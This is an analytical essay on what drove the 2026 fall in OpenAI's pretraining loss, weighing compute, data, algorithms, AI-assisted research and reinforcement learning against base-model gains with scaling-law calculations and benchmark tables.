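OpenAI published its losses without the parameter counts, data or training compute, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the 2026 drop in loss came from scale. OpenAI probably trained with much more compute, and its recovery from earlier trouble with pretraining explains much of why the drop came when it did. Whether extra compute could have produced the whole drop depends mostly on the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's code, which nobody knows.

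### Five possible causes

Four of the possible causes directly affect quantities in the Chinchilla formula. Larger models shrink the parameter term. More compute allows more parameters, more training tokens or both. Better data lowers the loss without adding tokens, because the text is cleaner or closer to the test text. Better algorithms, such as a new optimiser or architecture, let a run of the same size reach a lower loss.

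The other possible cause is help from AI systems, which acts indirectly. Agents that write code and run experiments can find better data and algorithms sooner, so a single improvement can count both as AI help and as better data or algorithms. According to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), Pachocki wrote that AI had begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms at OpenAI. Pachocki also thought this research could produce a rush of basic breakthroughs as early as 2027. Reinforcement learning can't explain the improvement, because OpenAI measures the loss of base models.

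Steady growth in compute lowers the loss without making it fall faster, so it can help explain the improvement but not why the improvement sped up.

### What the fall implies about compute

Take the fall from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.76, and suppose that OpenAI's models follow a law of the same form as Microsoft's, with the same exponent, 0.177. If E is the loss floor, then:

increase in effective compute = ((0.904 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.177)

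With Microsoft's floor of 0.696, the loss above the floor falls from 0.208 to 0.064, a factor of 3.25. Raising 3.25 to the power 1/0.177 gives an increase of about 780 times. With a floor of 0.5, the loss above the floor falls by a factor of only 1.55, and the increase is about 12 times.

| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor, before | Loss above the floor, after | Increase in effective compute |
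|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.760 | 2.7 times |
| 0.3 | 0.604 | 0.460 | 4.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.260 | 12 times |
| 0.6 | 0.304 | 0.160 | 38 times |
| 0.696 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 780 times |

The floor for OpenAI's data is unknown, and the exponent comes from another company's models. With a floor of 0.5, the exponent of 0.091 that Bu and colleagues found for one set of their models would make the increase nearly 130 times instead of 12.

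Effective compute grows with better data and algorithms as well as with more arithmetic, but the number of chips limits the arithmetic. Assuming GPT-4o's pretraining took 10^25 FLOP, a 780-fold increase would bring the total to 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP. At the speed of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 run, that would occupy about 2.2 million GB200 chips for three months. A 12-fold increase would need only about 34,000 chips for the same period, which is well within reach of a company that had some 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Better methods must therefore account for much of the improvement if the floor is near 0.7, but scale could account for all of it if the floor is 0.5 or lower.

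GPT-4.5 allows a rough check on the exponent borrowed from Microsoft. It had very roughly 5 to 20 times GPT-4's training compute, and its loss was 0.876 compared with GPT-4's 0.91. By Microsoft's exponent, that improvement would take only 1.6 times the compute if the loss floor is 0.5, or 2.7 times if it is 0.696. Even a floor of 0.76, a loss OpenAI has already reached, gives only about 4 times.

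So something is wrong with the comparison. OpenAI's exponent may be lower than Microsoft's, or the change of tokenizer after GPT-4 may hide part of the gain. GPT-4.5 may also have performed poorly for its training compute, which would fit Kourabi and Patel's claim that OpenAI had pretraining problems of its own.

### gw's explanation: a programme that recovered

On LessWrong, gw argues that those problems, and their repair, largely explain the break in METR's plot. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept adding chips. Once OpenAI fixed pretraining, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and then train larger models on compute it already had.

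The dates fit this explanation. OpenAI finished Spud, the base model of GPT-5.5, around March 2026, close to the February break that Cotra and colleagues found. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", the default that more dramatic explanations have to improve on, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out, but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

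Ordinary progress accumulated over two years might be enough to produce such a fall. The model with a loss of 0.76 came roughly 28 months after GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year, training compute would have risen about 43-fold in that period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, or 9 over 28 months.

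Together, the two trends would raise effective compute nearly 400-fold. With Microsoft's exponent, that would produce the whole fall if the floor were about 0.68, and a larger one if the floor were lower. Compute would supply a little over three-fifths of the increase in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, which counts every tenfold gain equally.

The calculation shows only that the fall need not have an extraordinary cause, since two years of normal gains can look like a sudden acceleration if they all arrive within a few months. It does not establish that OpenAI's compute grew 43-fold, because it relies on the exponent that GPT-4.5's results cast doubt on and on an efficiency trend measured at the loss of a small model from 2019.

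If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips, and other companies should show a weaker break or none. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an update METR wrote after Kaplan published Anthropic's curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. METR puts OpenAI's acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

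The weaker break at Anthropic supports gw's view that OpenAI's break is partly a recovery. But if Anthropic's pretraining also began improving faster, a repair at OpenAI can't be the only thing that changed in 2026.

### Better data or better recipes?

The research OpenAI saved up could have improved its data, its model designs or both. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared progress in the two between 2019 and 2025. For each year they took a public dataset and a published open recipe, which covers things like the architecture, optimiser and training schedule. They then trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10^19 FLOP.

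The recipes range from GPT-2's, from 2019, to OLMo-2's, a later open model. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the datasets include UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole internet. Such datasets use much more elaborate filters, for example a classifier trained to predict which text will make a model perform better.

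Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because the datasets differed and loss on one fixed text would not have been a fair comparison. They also trained some models several times from different random starting points, because OLMES scores are noisier than loss.

At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the factors multiply, the total gain is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year, with data supplying about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, since adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

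It is doubtful whether the figures of 12.0 and 3.7 apply at the frontier, because Microsoft used 2.4 million times as much compute for MAI-Base-2 as Patel and Han did for their largest runs. Those runs used about 10^19 FLOP, which by the Chinchilla ratio is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens.

Patel and Han themselves suspect that measuring recipes in small runs underestimates their benefit. Many innovations since 2019 have served mainly to make large runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication between chips can become too slow. A change that prevents these problems may save no compute in a small run, where they wouldn't have occurred.

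Small runs may also make careful filtering look more useful than it is for large models. Useless text takes up much of a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can learn a lot of it and still learn the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer training a large model would have to repeat it dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality. Patel and Han note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as the Chinchilla ratio recommends, which makes the shortage worse.

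On the other hand, the experiment captures hardly any of the benefit of newer datasets being larger, because a run with 6 billion tokens doesn't even use up OpenWebText. Microsoft would have had to repeat OpenWebText more than 5,000 times to train MAI-Base-2. At that scale, finding enough data may have been some of the most valuable progress in datasets.

The test also differs from OpenAI's. A filter that selects text because it raises benchmark scores could improve OLMES results much more than it improves predictions of OpenAI's code. Patel and Han did not examine synthetic data (text that models generate for training), which the leading laboratories use widely.

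Other estimates of the gain from data are lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though the developers of one new dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Patel and Han give good reason to think that data was a large part of OpenAI's backlog, but their figures can't be used to divide the 2026 decline among its causes.

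### Algorithms that work better at scale

Part of the improvement may depend on both scale and new ideas. Some algorithms save little compute in small runs and much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up figures for mixture of experts. Compared with a dense design, it might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Most of the saving at the larger scale would depend on both the new design and the extra compute.

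An algorithm behaves like this when it changes the exponent of the scaling law. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −a with an old design and −b with a new one, where b is larger. The new design then reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor proportional to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the compute the old design needs. If a is 0.10 and b is 0.11, this factor nearly doubles with each thousandfold increase in C. If a equals b, the factor is the same at every scale.

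Gundlach and colleagues looked for such effects in the history of language models. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Their transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. But reversing the main changes made to transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent.

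They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Reduction in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured logarithmically. In small runs, all the improvements over the period amount to less than a 100-fold gain, including rough allowances for better data and tokenizers. The Chinchilla correction grows with scale because following Kaplan's advice wasted a larger share of compute as training budgets grew.

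The extrapolation is long, and its result is sensitive to small errors in the LSTM's exponent. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning LSTMs at scale than transformers. The direction of the result is better supported than the figure of 352. That direction also fits the work of Chen and colleagues, whose growing models saved more compute in larger runs.

Multiplying the savings from separate improvements can also overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues got 21.7 times this way, but the improvements together gave only 7.9 times. Any list that assigns a multiplier to each of OpenAI's innovations could have the same problem.

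An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), found almost no sign of changing exponents. It fitted several statistical models to published results, including one that let the exponents change over time. The estimated changes were tiny, so Ho and colleagues left them out of their main model. They estimated that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold in total from 2012 to 2023.

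The two studies can disagree because developers used more compute almost every year, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and compute in a fit to historical models. In an experiment, researchers can vary compute while keeping the design fixed. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it has the same weakness as the historical record.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the design. The models' efficiency seems to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but it is always twice that of a dense transformer. The apparent progress comes entirely from extra compute.

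Davidson uses another invented example to illustrate how much this matters over a single year. In it, a company improves its methods and triples its compute between 2025 and 2026.

| Methods | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute that the 2025 methods would need for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2026 | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

Effective compute has risen tenfold, with a factor of 3 coming from plain compute. The new methods multiply effective compute by 2.5 at the old scale and by 3.3 at the new one. The extra factor of about 1.3 appears only when the company combines the new methods with the larger budget, so assigning it to either is a matter of convention. Davidson suspects that AI companies measure progress at the new scale, which credits the extra factor to the methods.

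In this example the overlap is small, because compute only tripled between the two models. It could be larger at OpenAI. If gw is right, the company introduced two years' worth of ideas and a large increase in compute within a few months, and some of those ideas may not have helped much on smaller runs.

OpenAI could measure the overlap as Davidson recommends, by training a small version of its latest model with the compute it used for an older one. If GPT-6.2's methods reached a loss of, say, 0.80 with GPT-4o's compute, most of the fall in loss would have come from better methods. If they reached only 0.88, most of the fall would have needed scale. Cunningham and colleagues likewise list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories among the field's biggest unknowns.

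### How much did AI systems help?

The most detailed outside evidence on AI-assisted research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026; summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on performance, training compute and staffing, reviewing employee surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

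METR's confidence about compute is significant because it saw figures that outsiders have not. But its finding concerns only the change of pace, so compute growing at a steady rate could still have supplied much of Anthropic's progress. The doubling is also uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks put it between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the 80 per cent figure.

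METR also measured the capability of finished models, which can improve faster without any change in pretraining. The writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, that this may have happened. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and no company's scores have sped up twice. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's scores sped up only because of large-scale reinforcement learning, which took effect there later than at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning doesn't change pretraining loss, so if that is the cause, METR's result is little evidence of why loss fell.

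Model size could be another part of the explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capability scores and suggested that the scores jumped when the company introduced the larger Mythos models. METR had argued against a jump alone as the explanation. dprkay found that a jump followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well, and attributed the steeper rise to Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own research. The graph has so few models that several explanations fit.

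A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, said that gains in compute efficiency, rather than compute itself, appear to be one very large part of the acceleration in AI research. That agrees with METR's finding about Anthropic, but it doesn't settle whether people or AI systems found the gains.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index had raised the productivity of AI research by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. In their model, the figure would have to reach 15 per cent for the acceleration of research to sustain itself without more staff or chips. The estimate relies on reported gains among AI engineers. There are signs that the effect has been growing.

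Google DeepMind gave scale more of the credit in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. It reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

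This is one of the few cases in which a leading laboratory has publicly credited a particular model's gains to compute. But the index measures finished models, and "more compute" could include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The laboratory also credited organisational investment, and did not say how much each contributed.

One of the company's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. In an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, he called it a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. Both accounts could be right if AI help became more important during the autumn, or if it allowed the company to keep improving at a steady pace as further improvements became harder to find. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Google to publish its perplexity scores. Those would show whether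 Gemini 4's pretraining had improved unusually fast, but Google would also have to disclose its training compute to show how much of the improvement came from scale.

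## Do larger base models or reinforcement learning add more to capability?

RL does not change a base model's loss, so when two models have the same loss but different capabilities, later training and longer reasoning probably account for most of the difference. Kaplan pointed to several such cases in a reply to OpenAI's figures. They suggest that, until late 2025, RL and longer reasoning added more to capability than better base models did. For 2025 and 2026 together, the only statistical estimate divides the capability gains about equally between the two, and it covers only open-weight models.

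### Models with nearly equal loss

机器之心 gives the losses and AECI scores. The losses can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
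| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, that is about 19 months of progress. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but does not limit how capable it can be.

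The gains from GPT-4o to o3 came from RL and longer reasoning together. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length, and o3 used more compute on each question. The two effects are a little easier to separate in the Claude models. Claude 3.6 gained 2.9 points over 3.5 before Anthropic offered a reasoning mode. Claude 3.7, the first Claude model with a reasoning mode, gained another 7.6.

Better pretraining helped too. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither model reasons before answering. OpenAI never released a model that combined GPT-4.5's base with o3's RL, so there is no comparison that would settle whether a larger base or RL adds more.

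The nearest substitute is GPT-5.5, which has a similar loss to GPT-4.5 but post-training that is 14 months newer. On the public ECI, Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5 at 137.6 and GPT-5.5 at 158.7, a gain of 21 points. OpenAI had made a similar gain earlier on weaker base models. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, 24 points more than the last version of GPT-4o, though its loss was hardly lower.

GPT-5.5 came out four months after GPT-5.2 and scored 5.4 points higher. The usual trend would have given about 5 points in that time. So its better base model did not produce a visible jump above the trend, although progress might have slowed without it.

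The two Fable models show that post-training can still add a lot to a much stronger base. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 about two months later, while its loss fell by only 0.002. That pace would add 28 points in a year, compared with about 16 for the Sonnet models from 3.5 to 3.7. However, two months is a short period, and AI help with research may have sped up Anthropic's post-training improvements.

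### Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models

Picking out pairs of models leaves room for choosing convenient ones. Ivanov instead fitted a single equation to 19 open-weight reasoning models:

ECI = a + b × base model's loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is the rate at which scores rise when loss stays the same. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year (95 per cent range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so scores at fixed loss rose 52 per cent as fast as scores at the frontier (95 per cent range 35 to 75 per cent).

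The equation fits well, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Small changes of method made little difference to the estimate. Restricting the sample to one developer changed it more, but 52 per cent stayed within the error range of every version Ivanov tried.

The 52 and 48 per cent shares cannot be attributed solely to RL and model size, respectively. Better data or algorithms can lower loss without any increase in size. The release date reflects everything apart from loss that improved over time, including RL, longer reasoning and closer tuning to benchmarks. Open-weight developers may also have distilled newer closed models, which would make their post-training look better than it was.

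The 52 per cent share also comes from dividing a figure for all 19 models (6.9 points) by a figure for only those that set records (13.3 points). If typical models improved more slowly than the record-setters, the true share at fixed loss would be higher.

Every model in the sample is already a reasoning model, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump from adding reasoning, which was large at OpenAI. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result holds for closed models. The equation adds the effects of loss and date, which builds in the assumption that better post-training adds the same number of points to a weak base model as to a strong one.

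### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL gains grow with compute. Pretraining loss falls towards a floor, but they measured a pass rate, the share of held-out problems that a model solves. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then flattens towards a ceiling:

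R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, C is the RL compute, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and used it to predict the rest.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling considerably. Many other popular changes, such as reordering the training problems, mainly affected how fast the model approached it. Letting the model write longer answers during training slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling, so this choice could look worse in a short experiment.

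Below the ceiling, gains from RL can still require a lot of compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord examined OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models and found that scores rose about half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute. Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent took about 100 times as much inference compute or about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Earlier research suggested that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT generations, improved a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so matching the gain from one GPT generation would take about a millionfold increase in RL compute.

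These figures are compatible with the large gains of 2024 and 2025 because RL started at about 1 per cent of pretraining compute, so the first hundredfold increase was feasible and brought it only to about the level of pretraining. The remaining ten-thousandfold increase would take 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining. dprkay suspects that RL's share of training compute may already be too high to double again.

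Ord's estimate is based on a few charts, mostly of scores in a mathematics competition, and assumes a fixed training method. Better tasks and algorithms reduce the compute needed for RL, as they do for pretraining. OpenAI's models kept improving in 2025 even though their pretraining loss stayed at its old level. GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, scored 3.3 ECI points higher. This does not refute Ord's estimate, since OpenAI may have used a lot of compute or found better methods.

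### Does a larger base make RL more effective?

RL might add more to a larger base model because it strengthens the kinds of attempt that succeed, and so needs some successes to work with. Suppose a small model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and a large model once in 100. If each makes 16 attempts, the small model has a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one success and the large model a 15 per cent chance. RL will often have no successful attempt by the small model to reinforce.

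But each attempt by a large model takes more compute. If the large model has ten times as many active parameters, the small model can make about 160 attempts with the same compute, which also gives it a 15 per cent chance of success. A larger base reduces the compute RL needs on a problem only if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it raises the compute per attempt.

The pass-rate formula can show how a higher ceiling might save compute. In this invented example, both models have B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours. The smaller model starts at 30 per cent with a ceiling of 60 per cent, and the larger starts at 35 per cent with a ceiling of 70 per cent.

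| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| 10,000 | 57.3% | 66.8% |
| 100,000 | 59.7% | 69.7% |

The larger model reaches 57.3 per cent after about 1,750 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what the smaller model needs. The smaller model cannot reach 66.8 per cent, however much RL it gets.

Khatri and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared a dense model with 8 billion parameters to Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters. Scout had a clearly higher performance ceiling and outperformed the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute. This is the best direct evidence that a stronger base model helps RL. But it comes from one pair of models far below frontier scale, and they also differed in design and pretraining.

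Published ECI scores allow a broader but less controlled comparison. The last column is based on the assumption that scores rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in total parameters.

| Family | Sizes (total parameters) | ECI | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7 and 70 billion | 98.4 and 113.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 and 405 billion | 115.4 and 129.0 | 8 |
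| gpt-oss (2025) | 20 and 120 billion | 136.8 and 140.7 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 (2026) | 35 and 397 billion | 144.0 and 147.2 | 3 |

Size seems to matter less in the newer families, which went through RL for reasoning. This seems to count against the idea that RL widens a large model's lead. But the Llama models are dense, while the others are mixtures of experts, in which extra total parameters add less. Developers may also have distilled the small models from larger ones, in which case a large base contributed to the small models' scores. Several scores are uncertain by a few points either way.

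Anthropic's latest releases come closer to a controlled comparison. 机器之心 reports that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through post-training in the same batch, but Fable was built on a larger and stronger base. Fable had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4 on the AECI, while Opus had a loss of 0.243 and scored 177.4.

If every reduction of 0.006 in loss were worth 2 points, the fall in loss for Anthropic's models from 0.279 to 0.237 since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would account for 14 of the 39 points gained, or 36 per cent. This is below the 48 per cent left over in Ivanov's estimate. Noise could change the answer greatly because a gap of 2 points is so small, and Anthropic may not have given the two models equal amounts of RL. Still, in both calculations, better base models account for a large share of recent progress, but less than half.

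### Which kinds of capability improved?

The balance may be different outside mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress accelerated on three of four measures when reasoning models appeared: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing), and an index of mathematics tests. On these three measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

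The three measures that accelerated lean heavily towards mathematics and programming. Both suit RL because a computer can check the answers, and the laboratories had tried to improve their models' performance in them. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each task, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not concentrated on that setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

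Same-loss comparisons on the ECI and AECI may therefore overstate how much RL improves performance on work in general. GPT-4.5's clearest advantages over GPT-4o included factual knowledge, which a model learns mostly in pretraining. A customer who needs broad knowledge might value a better base model more than the indices suggest.

### Did RL or Mythos speed up Anthropic's progress?

The two explanations also lead to different accounts of when capabilities sped up. Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models between those dates, in September, so RL is a natural explanation, but models also began using more inference compute in the same months.

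nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was the same RL effect arriving late, argues that the 2024 break was really OpenAI's. Its models overtook the others and so set the pace for the whole frontier. Many people have credited Anthropic's later change to coding agents, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because agents were too weak in 2024.

Claude 3.7 could already reason in February 2025, so this account has to explain the delay. Perhaps Anthropic did not use RL on a large enough scale until later. The account also cannot fully explain 2026, when Anthropic's pretraining loss fell faster too.

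The rival explanation is that the much larger Mythos models caused a jump. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough test. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, Anthropic gained about 13 ECI points a year. From then until June 2026 the rate depends on whether the Mythos line counts:

| End point | ECI | Points per year since Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) | 157.7 | 16 |
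| Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026) | 162.5 | 21 |

Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by about 30 per cent without the Mythos line and about 70 per cent with it. The rates behind these percentages are each based on only two models, so they could easily be off by several points a year. Fable 5 scored nearly 5 points more than Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, and that gap is hard to attribute to two weeks of better RL.

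The jump also spread quickly to smaller models. Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, scored 161.6, less than a point below Fable 5. dprkay calculated that Anthropic's other models had recently been improving at 34.8 AECI points a year, faster than the Mythos line's 27 to 29, and suggested that Anthropic was distilling Mythos into them. If so, some of the improvement in Opus that looks like the result of better post-training came originally from a larger base model.

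dprkay thinks Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times its old speed for much of 2026 and reached twice that speed only recently. Use of Mythos in Anthropic's own research would explain the later increase. This is close to the third explanation, METR's, which gives AI assistance most of the credit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's finding and says it matches what Anthropic and OpenAI have been saying.

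The evidence best fits a mixture of causes. Anthropic's progress had begun to speed up before Mythos, so model size cannot explain the start of the acceleration. Mythos then brought a jump that RL alone would not easily produce. It is hard to judge from scores how much of the later acceleration came from AI assistance, because AI can improve both pretraining and RL.

### Why loss broke trend when capability did not

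Loss for OpenAI's models began falling several times faster in early 2026, yet neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, changed pace at that point. If base models drive capability, both indices should have started rising faster too.

According to Techkoll's summary, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested on 5 December 2026 that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. They think progress in this ability can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on the two sources of capability in different proportions over time. Both indices let a model use as many tokens as help it, so they measure the combined effect.

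An invented example shows how the total could stay steady:

| Period | ECI points a year from better base models | ECI points a year from better use of tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2026 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The hypothesis fits the OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparisons, whose loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to o3 while they learned to reason at length. But it explains the steady pace of the indices only if the easy gains from longer reasoning had become smaller by 2026, just as pretraining recovered, which would be a convenient coincidence.

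METR published the hypothesis in a research note, which gets less review than its reports and does not necessarily represent the organisation's view. Researchers could test it by giving every model the same small token limit. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's scores under that limit should follow loss more closely, rising slowly until 2025 and faster in 2026.

Other explanations are possible. OpenAI's loss on its own code may have improved more than its general prediction did, or the indices may be too imprecise to show a break within a few months. The ECI's scale could also obscure a break, because a one-point gain at 160 may not represent the same real improvement as a one-point gain at 130.

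### Longer reasoning

A finished model can also score higher simply by using more inference compute. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that spend more computation on each answer, and Epoch AI has scored several of them:

| Model | Standard ECI | Pro ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
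| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro's advantage equals two or three months of progress at the frontier. The gain seems to have grown, which might mean that newer models make better use of extra computation, but the uncertainty on most of these scores is as large as the gains.

The standard versions already reason at length, so the table measures only the last part of the benefit of reasoning. Comparing Alibaba's July 2025 versions of Qwen3-235B comes closer to measuring all of it. The version that answers directly scored 139.0, and the one that reasons first scored 144.8. But the 5.7-point difference also includes the effect of the training that taught the second version to reason.

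Results for individual jobs show how quickly the returns can shrink. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Test | Model | Lowest effort (cost per task) | Highest effort tested (cost per task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law) | Opus 5.5 | 52.1% ($0.13) | 55.4% ($0.52) |
| PRBench (finance and law) | GPT-6.2 Sol | 37.0% ($0.015) | 40.2% ($0.060) |
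| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | Opus 5.5 | 29.1% ($0.07) | 35.8% ($0.39) |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | GPT-6.2 Sol | 16.9% ($0.027) | 22.0% ($0.056) |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | Opus 5.5 | 16.3% ($2.35) | 18.5% ($6.40) |
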